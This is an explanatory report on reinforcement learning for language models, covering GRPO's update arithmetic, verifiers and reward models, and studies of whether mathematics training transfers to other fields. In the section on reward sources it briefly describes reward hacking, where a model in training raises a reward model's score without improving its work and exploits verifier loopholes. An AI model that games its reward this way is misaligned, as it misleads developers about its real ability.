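# The limits of reinforcement learning for general model improvement, and diminishing returns from scaling

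## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities it assigns. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train a model. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters) makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

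For several years, developers used RL mainly to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. They now use it to make models more capable, especially at mathematics and programming. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, connects this shift with the growing saturation of the data used in earlier stages of training. Researchers disagree about how much RL can improve a general-purpose model. Training on mathematics may or may not help a model draft a contract, further training may bring smaller and smaller gains, and a model may lose existing skills as it learns new ones.

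### The stages of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The actual next token is the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label the data and the dataset can be enormous. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a user's question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

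Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers, written by people or by another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a training sequence that many later developers adopted. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model, and used SFT on about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) with demonstration answers written by contractors. The contractors also ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a second network to predict human preferences. Finally, the team trained the model with RL on 31,000 prompts that had no human answers or rankings.

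In RL, the model generates its own training examples. Researchers call these on-policy data, where "policy" means the model that chooses what to output, and they call one complete attempt a rollout. In SFT, an example answer shows the model what to write at every token, whereas an RL score measures only how good the whole attempt was, often with a single 0 or 1 for thousands of tokens. The advantage of scoring is that people only need to recognise a good answer, not know how to write one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists it as an open question when such yes-or-no rewards carry enough information and when a model needs more informative ones.

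DeepSeek-AI sees another drawback to imitation. Human answers tend to leave out the reflection and checking that people do while solving a problem, and a model that copies them has little chance of finding a better method than its examples contain. The company therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly on the pre-trained network, with no SFT. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then SFT again, then RL again. "Before RL" can thus mean different things for different models. In this report's comparisons, "base model" means the model just before the RL stage under discussion, whatever training came earlier.

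RL initially accounted for a small share of the computation (compute) used in training. For R1-Zero, it took 100,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. It also notes that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its successor, o3.

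### One update, step by step

Developers can use several RL algorithms. Much of the research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1.

During training, a model might attempt one mathematics problem eight times. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two attempts are right, those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0.

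The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. Division gives about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. These numbers are the advantages:

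A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update always favours some attempts at the expense of others.

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. For each token, the optimiser computes the change to the parameters that would make the token more probable given the text before it. It moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage, and averages these moves over the group. Afterwards, the two successful attempts are slightly more probable and the six failures slightly less so. The probabilities of other texts also shift because the same parameters produce them, which is how practice on one problem can affect performance on another.

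Two methods keep each update to the model small. Clipping limits the credit an attempt can receive once its probability has moved far from its value when the model produced the attempt. A penalty also pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself, though Khatri and colleagues omit it, as in other large training runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

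GRPO assigns credit crudely, because an unnecessary detour in a correct solution gets the same advantage as the decisive step. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process supervision, in which a model scores each step of the reasoning, but the plain version gives only one score, at the end. GRPO was attractive because it needs fewer computing resources than an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, similar in size to the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

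The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes in a group of eight.

| Right attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula would divide zero by zero. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts succeed. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the problem in that round because no attempt scored higher than another.

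Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a problem is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction. For a group of G attempts with k successes, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The direction is the average change that favours the right attempts minus the average change that favours the wrong ones. The multiplier is therefore largest when half the attempts are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

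A group of G attempts at a problem gives no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, and over 99% for one it solves once in a thousand tries. Larger groups help but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that recovering 95% of the signal of a very large group takes 11 attempts when the success rate is 50%, and 69 when it is 5%.

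So with RL of this kind, a model learns only from problems that it already solves some of the time. Problems that it never solves, or now solves every time, contribute nothing to an update. This follows from the arithmetic of a single update, and it does not settle whether repeated training on the problems in between gradually enables the model to solve harder ones.

Two often-discussed variants of GRPO change how it uses the standard deviation. DAPO replaces groups in which every attempt earns the same reward with newly sampled ones. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation, which shifts weight from very hard and very easy problems towards the middle. A problem with one success in eight attempts then counts for 44% as much as an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from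 Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a trade-off. It notes that the division favours problems on which the attempts mostly agree, but that without it a rare success on a hard problem counts for less, even though it may be just what a developer wants the model to learn from.

### Where the score comes from

GRPO works with any source of reward. The two main sources are verifiers and reward models.

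A verifier is a program that checks whether an attempt is correct. In mathematics, it takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and compares it with a reference answer. In programming, it runs the code against test cases. Training with verifiers is usually called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied it to mathematics and to following instructions when a program can check the result. A verifier can also contain a language model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small one on questions from many fields, because correct answers written in words seldom match letter for letter, but the model still needs a reference answer for comparison.

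A reward model is a second neural network that reads a request and a response and scores the response without a reference answer. It is trained on judgements of which of two responses is better. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors made these judgements. DeepSeek-AI used DeepSeek-V3 to judge helpfulness, comparing each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed.

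Verifiers suit competition mathematics, programming exercises with tests, logic puzzles and factual questions with short answers. A reward model can score all of these, as well as conversation, advice, summaries and fiction, which have no reference answer. But its scores only predict what a judge would prefer, so a model in training can learn to raise its score without writing anything better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models on reasoning tasks for that reason, and it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. It considers large-scale RL on tasks without a reliable score, such as writing, an open problem.

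Verifiers have loopholes too. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks for a lucky guess, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong on untested inputs. But verifiers cost little to run and are hard to fool with persuasive writing, so developers have the strongest reason to run RL where verifiers exist. Much of what people want from a general model can't be checked this way, and the question of transfer is whether RL on verifiable tasks improves the model on those other tasks as well.

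### Measuring gains and losses

Transfer is a change in performance, positive or negative, on tasks unlike those used in training. Researchers call a test in-domain if it belongs to the same field as the training tasks and out-of-domain if it does not. The boundary is partly a matter of choice, so a claim of out-of-domain improvement is stronger in some papers than in others. Khatri and colleagues track their training runs on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. *DeepSeekMath* classifies only the two English mathematics benchmarks whose questions appeared in the RL training as in-domain, and all other benchmarks, including Chinese ones, as out-of-domain. Yin and colleagues study transfer between mathematics and open-ended conversation, which are much further apart.

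The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with one attempt per problem, and pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual estimate. For each problem, draw n attempts (at least N of them), count the c correct ones, and compute

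1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n all turn out wrong. With two right in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Averaging over all problems gives the score on the benchmark. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^N gives 0.68 for the same case, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

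Chen and colleagues point out that pass@N is equivalent to letting an oracle pick the best of N attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests has something like that oracle, but a person who wants one answer to a medical question does not. At large N, pass@N measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve within N attempts. A model that scores higher than another at pass@1 can score lower at pass@N.

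Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new, as when a stage of mathematics training damages the programming ability from the stage before. Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment tax" for a related loss, a drop in performance on standard language tests after RL from human feedback, and they try to reduce it by mixing pre-training text into the RL updates. Continual learning aims for a model that keeps learning from new experience over a long period without losing what it knew. In ordinary RL, the developer chooses the tasks in advance, trains the model on them for a set number of steps and then freezes the parameters, so success there does not yet show that a model could keep learning for years.

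### Narrow gains, costly gains and gains that stop

Critics of RL make at least three different claims, and a reader can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another. The first is that gains are narrow, so the model improves at what it practised and hardly at all elsewhere. The second is that returns diminish, so each further unit of compute, data or money produces a smaller gain than the last. The third is that gains plateau, so that beyond some point more training of the same kind brings almost no improvement.

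Any of these can hold without the others. Training might make a model steadily and cheaply better at competition mathematics and do nothing for its legal work. It might help in every field at once, but at ten times the cost for each new step. Returns can also diminish for a very long time without any plateau, until progress ends because the budget runs out. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reader's notes on the forum LessWrong about essays by the philosopher Toby Ord, moves in a single sentence from poor scaling laws to the claim that progress will "hit a wall fairly quickly" unless some new source of improvement turns up. Poor scaling makes progress expensive, but a separate argument is needed to show that progress will hit a wall.

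Narrowness, diminishing returns and plateaus also require different evidence. Researchers can test for narrowness with tasks outside the training field, and for diminishing returns by measuring performance at several levels of compute. To find a plateau, they must either train until the score flattens or fit a curve and estimate its asymptote, the level it approaches but never reaches. A plateau found for one model, set of tasks and training method may move if any of these changes.

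Charts of these results nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. If a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% at those three points, the chart shows a straight line, even though the first gain of ten percentage points took 9,000 extra GPU-hours and the second took 90,000. The main warning of Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) is that a straight line on such a chart shows diminishing returns, because compute must rise exponentially for constant progress. At a plateau, the line goes flat even on the logarithmic axis. This must happen near 100% with any method, because scores can't go higher.

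An improved method can shift the line to the left, so that it reaches the same score with a fixed fraction of the former compute, say a third. It can also make the slope steeper, which helps more because each further gain then takes a smaller multiple of compute, or raise the plateau, which allows scores that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. Forethought argues that telling these changes apart requires measuring both methods over overlapping ranges of compute, but developers often publish charts without any overlap.

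In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord distinguishes the compute used for RL during training from inference compute, which the model uses while answering, for example to reason at greater length. RL often teaches a model to write longer answers, so the two tend to rise together, and part of the slope in a chart of performance against one may come from the other.

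## Released models tested outside their training fields

The simplest test for narrow gains compares published RL-trained models with their base models on questions from fields outside the RL training. Such surveys cover many training methods, but the two models in each pair usually differ in more than RL. Two research groups therefore followed their surveys with their own training runs, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group found that gains mostly stay in fields resembling the training tasks, while the other found that RL on mathematics alone made a model better at nearly everything they tested.

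### Eighteen models and sixteen benchmarks

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They found 31 that had definitely gone through RL and kept 12, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, publicly disclosed RL data, and base models that could already follow instructions. They then added a small programming model and larger versions of several models, for a total of 18, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

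Hu and colleagues tested each model and its base model on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics, from school word problems (GSM8K) to a competition for strong American students (AIME), and seven cover programming. The other five, which they call knowledge-intensive, cover medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

On average, pass@1 was 2.87 percentage points higher after RL on in-domain benchmarks and 3.19 points lower on out-of-domain ones. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training fields, but results varied widely. DeepCoder-1.5B gained 4.6 points in-domain and 4.0 outside, which is nearly complete transfer, while Skywork-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model, gained 7.0 in-domain and lost 26.4 outside.

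Eight of the 18 models also got worse in their training fields. The average in-domain change is positive only because of two models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points. The other 16 average −0.2 points in-domain and −3.7 out-of-domain. The survey is therefore better evidence that RL-trained models often get worse outside their training fields than that they reliably improve within them.

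The most extreme case is Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, a programming model that practised on tasks it had generated itself. It gained 30.1 points on programming and lost 23.3 on everything else. Hu and colleagues argue that narrowness must come from RL itself, since this model had almost no outside training data to overfit. But the loss is mostly in one benchmark, LegalBench, where accuracy fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. The model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, and on GSM8K it went from 11.4% to 80.1%. A plain average of the nine changes would be a gain of 14 points. The published average is negative because Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems, so a large benchmark can outweigh several small ones. (In a separate comparison of model sizes, they put the same model's out-of-domain loss at 38.8 points.)

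Some of these swings are also too large to be changes in ability alone. TabFact tests whether a model can tell if a statement about a table is true or false, so guessing should score about 50%. Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on it, and the base model of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B scored only 22.8%. Scores so far below chance suggest that many answers were missing or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. An unreadable answer is still a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence about whether reasoning transfers. The same problem can inflate gains, since a model that only learns to format its answers correctly will seem to have improved at mathematics.

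Models trained with RL on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, and lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Gains also carried over between the two technical fields. Models trained only on mathematics gained 4.8 points on programming, and models trained only on programming gained 15.4 on mathematics.

Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on less structured material gained 21.4 points on mathematics and 12.2 on programming. These gains seem to come mainly from Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which scored 56.2% on AIME, compared with 2.9% for its base model. The two models trained on finance got worse on three of the four mathematics benchmarks.

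### Three models from one base

To remove the differences between developers' methods, Hu and colleagues trained three models themselves. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1. The researchers trained one on mathematics problems, another on programming problems, and the third on questions from other subjects, with 40,000 examples each. They used GRPO with the same settings for all three and made one pass through each dataset.

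The scores below are percentages of correct answers on nine of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | Base model | RL on mathematics | RL on programming | RL on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
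| HumanEval | Programming | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| PubMedQA | Medicine | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | Law | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

After practice on mathematics, the model scored higher on six of the seven programming benchmarks. After practice on programming, it did slightly better on two mathematics benchmarks and worse on the other two, and its programming results were also uneven. The evidence that the two fields help each other therefore comes mostly from the survey of released models.

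Training on mathematics or programming did not help with law or finance. LegalBench scores hardly changed, and FinBench scores fell by 7.3 points after mathematics training and 4.8 after programming training. In medicine, both models improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other. The mathematics model's score fell by 1.8 points across all out-of-domain benchmarks combined, while its in-domain score rose by 3.1.

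The model trained on other subjects improved on all four mathematics benchmarks, though by about one point or less on three of them, and Hu and colleagues found no noticeable change in programming overall. It got worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, the field it was trained in, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. Hu and colleagues conclude that such subjects have too little in common for practice on one to help with another. Another possible reason is that the tests depend on facts. A model that answers about a quarter of MedQA's questions correctly may not know enough medicine, and RL that rewards only right answers cannot directly supply missing facts.

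As a check, Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with DAPO instead of GRPO and got almost the same result, a gain of 4.0 points in-domain and a loss of 1.3 outside. A different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 6.5 points in-domain and 1.4 outside. They emphasise that the in-domain change exceeds the outside change by about five points in every case. But whether RL on mathematics harms other abilities depends more on the sign of the outside change than on this gap, and the sign changed with the base model.

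Longer training widened the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. After 100 steps of RL on mathematics, the model had gained 1.7 points in-domain and lost 0.3 out-of-domain. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5, with most of the in-domain gain coming in the first 400 steps. The out-of-domain loss was small at every point, so the run appears to have improved the model's mathematics more than it harmed its other abilities.

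Hu and colleagues suggest that transfer between fields depends on how similar their reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for instance as planning, calculation or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields, using a divergence that is zero for identical mixes. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive fields, and 0.69 between programming and those fields. This fits the finding that gains transfer between mathematics and programming. It can't explain one-way transfer, though, because the divergence between two fields, such as finance and mathematics, is by definition the same in both directions.

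### Mathematics alone, by RL and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came to a more favourable view of RL, largely because they compared it with SFT as well as with the base model. They tested more than 20 open-weight models, all strong at mathematics, on three groups of four benchmarks. The first group covered mathematics, the second covered other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exam questions), and the third covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following formatting instructions.

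A model's relative gain on a benchmark is its score minus its base model's score, divided by the base model's score. The Transferability Index is the average relative gain in one of the non-mathematical groups divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. Many of the models had a negative index in at least one group, so they improved in mathematics but got worse elsewhere. The training method predicted whether a model had a negative index better than its size or architecture did. RL-trained models had consistently higher values, while SFT-trained models often had negative values on tasks that need little reasoning.

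Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, either with the long reasoning it writes in its thinking mode or with the shorter solutions it writes otherwise. The average scores in per cent were:

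| Benchmark group | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues print averages of 60.0 for RL and 45.2 for SFT on short solutions, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1.)

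RL produced the best average in all three groups, and SFT sharply lowered scores on the tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, the base model scored 69.2%, the RL model 70.0% and the two SFT models about 42%. In the group covering other kinds of reasoning, all three trained models rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 70% on the planning benchmark ACPBench. Such a large rise after every kind of mathematics training suggests that the base model had trouble giving answers in the expected form. RL still did best on the other three benchmarks in that group, raising their average from 36.6% to 46.2%, compared with 37.5% for SFT on long reasoning.

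ACPBench also distorts the index. The RL model's relative gain on this one benchmark is about 500%, which accounts for most of its index value for other reasoning. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a very small gain there inflates it. For these reasons, the sign of the index is more useful than its size. SFT on short solutions, for example, barely improved mathematics and has a value of 741.5, compared with 79.6 for RL, even though RL scored higher in every group.

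Huan and colleagues' proposed explanation is that RL changes the model less than SFT does. They measured how far each trained model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT on short solutions. They also asked for a resignation email. In the RL model's answer, 14 tokens had a different rank among the base model's likely choices, compared with 158 in an SFT model's answer, many of which were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had learned to deliberate at length and did so even for a short email.

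Measurements of the networks' internal activity support the explanation less well. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift in activity was almost the same for the RL model (36.9) and the model trained with SFT on long reasoning (38.2), yet their scores differed by 32 points.

The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for ICML 2026, revises the explanation after further experiments. It attributes transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it generated itself, whether through RL or supervised learning. Such training should change the model's usual way of writing less than training on someone else's text. If this is right, good transfer is not specific to rewards, and supervised training on the model's own output could also achieve it.

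### The same mathematics with a different base model

The favourable result depends partly on the model that Huan and colleagues chose. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on identical mathematics problems from the same collection. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming but not in every other field.

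SFT results also depended on the base model. After training on solutions by Qwen3-32B, the Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks, while Gemma got worse on every benchmark outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B's solutions suit a smaller Qwen model better than a model from another family. The comparison by Huan and colleagues therefore didn't disadvantage SFT with an unsuitable teacher.

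Gemma-3-12B-IT had also been through instruction training, while Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained. A model that has only been pre-trained has more to gain from any training that teaches it to finish a solution and state an answer, and this can improve its scores in every field. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose base models that already had this skill, which may be one reason they found less transfer. The two studies also used different tests, but their results differ less than their conclusions do. Mathematics training helped programming in both studies, and Huan and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.6 points on medical exam questions.

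*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides more evidence for positive transfer. The researchers trained a specialist model in each of four fields, including mathematics, general reasoning and SQL database queries, and tested each one in the other three. For each pairing, they calculated a lower bound on accuracy, which is more cautious than a raw test score. The bound exceeded the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve pairings. Mathematics was the best training field, with bounds above the base model's accuracy in all three other fields, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. The worst pairing was the SQL specialist tested on mathematics, where the bound was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy.

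### Training on the test itself

All these comparisons use benchmark scores, and most claims that an RL method generalises rest on a benchmark's own division into a training split and a test split. A model trains on the first and takes the second, which contains problems it has never seen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much this separation matters by also training models directly on the test split. They define the Oracle Performance Gap as

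OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

where P_test is the test accuracy of a model trained on the test split and P_train is the test accuracy of a model trained on the training split. A large gap would mean that seeing the test problems in advance is a real advantage.

With RL, models scored hardly any better on a benchmark's test split after training on that split than after training on the training split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two on four benchmarks, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all eight gaps were between −0.8% and 1.1%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before RL and 74.0% after RL on either split. RL on a tenth of the training split was enough for 73.6%. The gaps were similarly small with the DAPO algorithm, with a Llama model, and on benchmarks for medicine and logic.

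SFT gave a very different result. The same model scored 42.0% on MATH after SFT on worked solutions from the training split, 35% lower than the 64.2% it scored after SFT on the test split. Both scores are below the model's original 68.8%, so this SFT was harmful overall, but the model had clearly memorised some of the test.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two splits are too alike for a test score to measure generalisation. If training on a few hundred similar problems helps as much as training on the test itself, a gain on the test split is evidence of improvement only on that type of problem. Another possible explanation is that RL is a poor way to memorise answers, because it never shows the model a solution. The gap between training on the two splits would then be small on any benchmark. The smaller model's results fit this explanation, since RL on the MATH test split raised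 its score only from 62.2% to 64.6%. On either reading, a developer who reports a gain on held-out problems from the same benchmark has shown improvement within a field but has not tested whether it transfers to others.

The researchers then looked for weaknesses that are not visible in the usual scores. In one test, they arranged nearly 45,000 mathematics problems by similarity of meaning, trained the models on 2,000 that were close together, and tested them on five groups at increasing distances. The larger model gained 7.3 points on the nearest group, 5.0 on the middle one and 1.3 on the fourth, but lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.3 on the nearest group and lost 3.8 on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems, but the results declined steadily with distance in both models, so the benefit of training can evidently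 disappear even within mathematics.

Training difficulty also affected scores, much more for the smaller model than for the larger one. On the hardest of five levels, the smaller model scored 22.5% before RL, 32.5% after training on the easiest level and 47.5% after training on the hardest. The larger model scored between 47.5% and 55% regardless of which level it had trained on.

In another test, Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed a rule in each problem, for example by stating that addition comes before multiplication. The larger RL-trained model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones, often because it applied the usual rule anyway. This shows that the model does not reason flexibly, but the researchers give no score for the model before RL, so RL may have strengthened the habit, weakened it or left it unchanged.

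### Model size and training methods

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest that Hu and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. They compared smaller and larger versions within four families and found no sign that larger models transfer better. DeepCoder gained 4.0 points out of domain at 1.5 billion parameters but lost 5.7 at 14 billion. Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 2.6 points at 3 billion, lost heavily at 7 billion, and gained 24.3 at 14 billion. Four families with such erratic results are too few to support a forecast for models many times larger.

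The models' training recipes differ even more than their sizes. Seven of the 18 started from models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers, so they had picked up much of R1's style of reasoning before their own RL began. For these seven, the survey measures what a further round of RL adds and may miss transfer that came from the earlier training. In other cases, the developer may have combined RL with SFT, and the comparison then counts the effects of both as effects of RL.

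Hu and colleagues collected their list in April 2025, and the models that Huan and colleagues surveyed date from about the same time. Developers have since put much more compute into RL. A survey like this can also only include models with public parameters and disclosed RL data, which excludes most of the strongest ones. If a developer now trains a model with RL on legal and financial tasks, those fields are in-domain, so a higher LegalBench score would no longer be evidence of transfer.

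## Experiments that vary the training tasks and the reward

Researchers can seldom identify what caused a gain by surveying released models, because the training tasks, the reward and the rest of the training recipe all differ at once. When they train their own models, they can change one part of the recipe at a time. Such experiments have found strong transfer between mathematics, programming and chat, weak transfer between interactive environments, and almost none between some programming benchmarks. Nearly all of these experiments use Qwen models, which makes some of the gains hard to interpret.

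### Mathematics, web questions and chat

RL with a verifier usually uses mathematics problems, and RL with a reward model usually uses chat requests. If the chat-trained model is better at conversation, either the requests or the reward could be the cause. Yin and colleagues therefore varied the two separately.

The main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters, and used PPO on 5,000 prompts. The model went through the prompts 15 times and made about 61,000 attempts, roughly 1% of the number in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs.

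The mathematics prompts were competition problems from the MATH collection. The web prompts were questions with reference answers, mostly on science and engineering. The chat prompts were varied requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues trained on the mathematics and web prompts once with a verifier and once with a reward model. They used only the reward model for the chat prompts, which have no reference answers.

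The table gives the results as percentages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test conversational ability. In both, a judge model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
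| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training with a verifier raised the programming score on HumanEval from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. Chat training with a reward model scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for mathematics training with a verifier, a difference of three problems in 500. Repeating another run with a different random seed changed most scores by up to 2.1 points, so the 0.6-point gap could be due to chance. Mathematics training kept a small lead only on AIME, the hardest mathematics test.

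The runs differed much more in conversation. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 29.9% after mathematics training with a verifier, 35.1% after web training with a verifier, and 61.2% after chat training with a reward model. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped the verifier runs, since General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored 30.3%.

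Changing the reward alone brought only a small gain. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 with the web prompts. Correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in quality, so learning to prefer the better ones does little to improve a model's conversation. Training with a verifier can't teach this preference on any prompts, because a clear explanation and a barely readable one earn the same reward if their final answers match.

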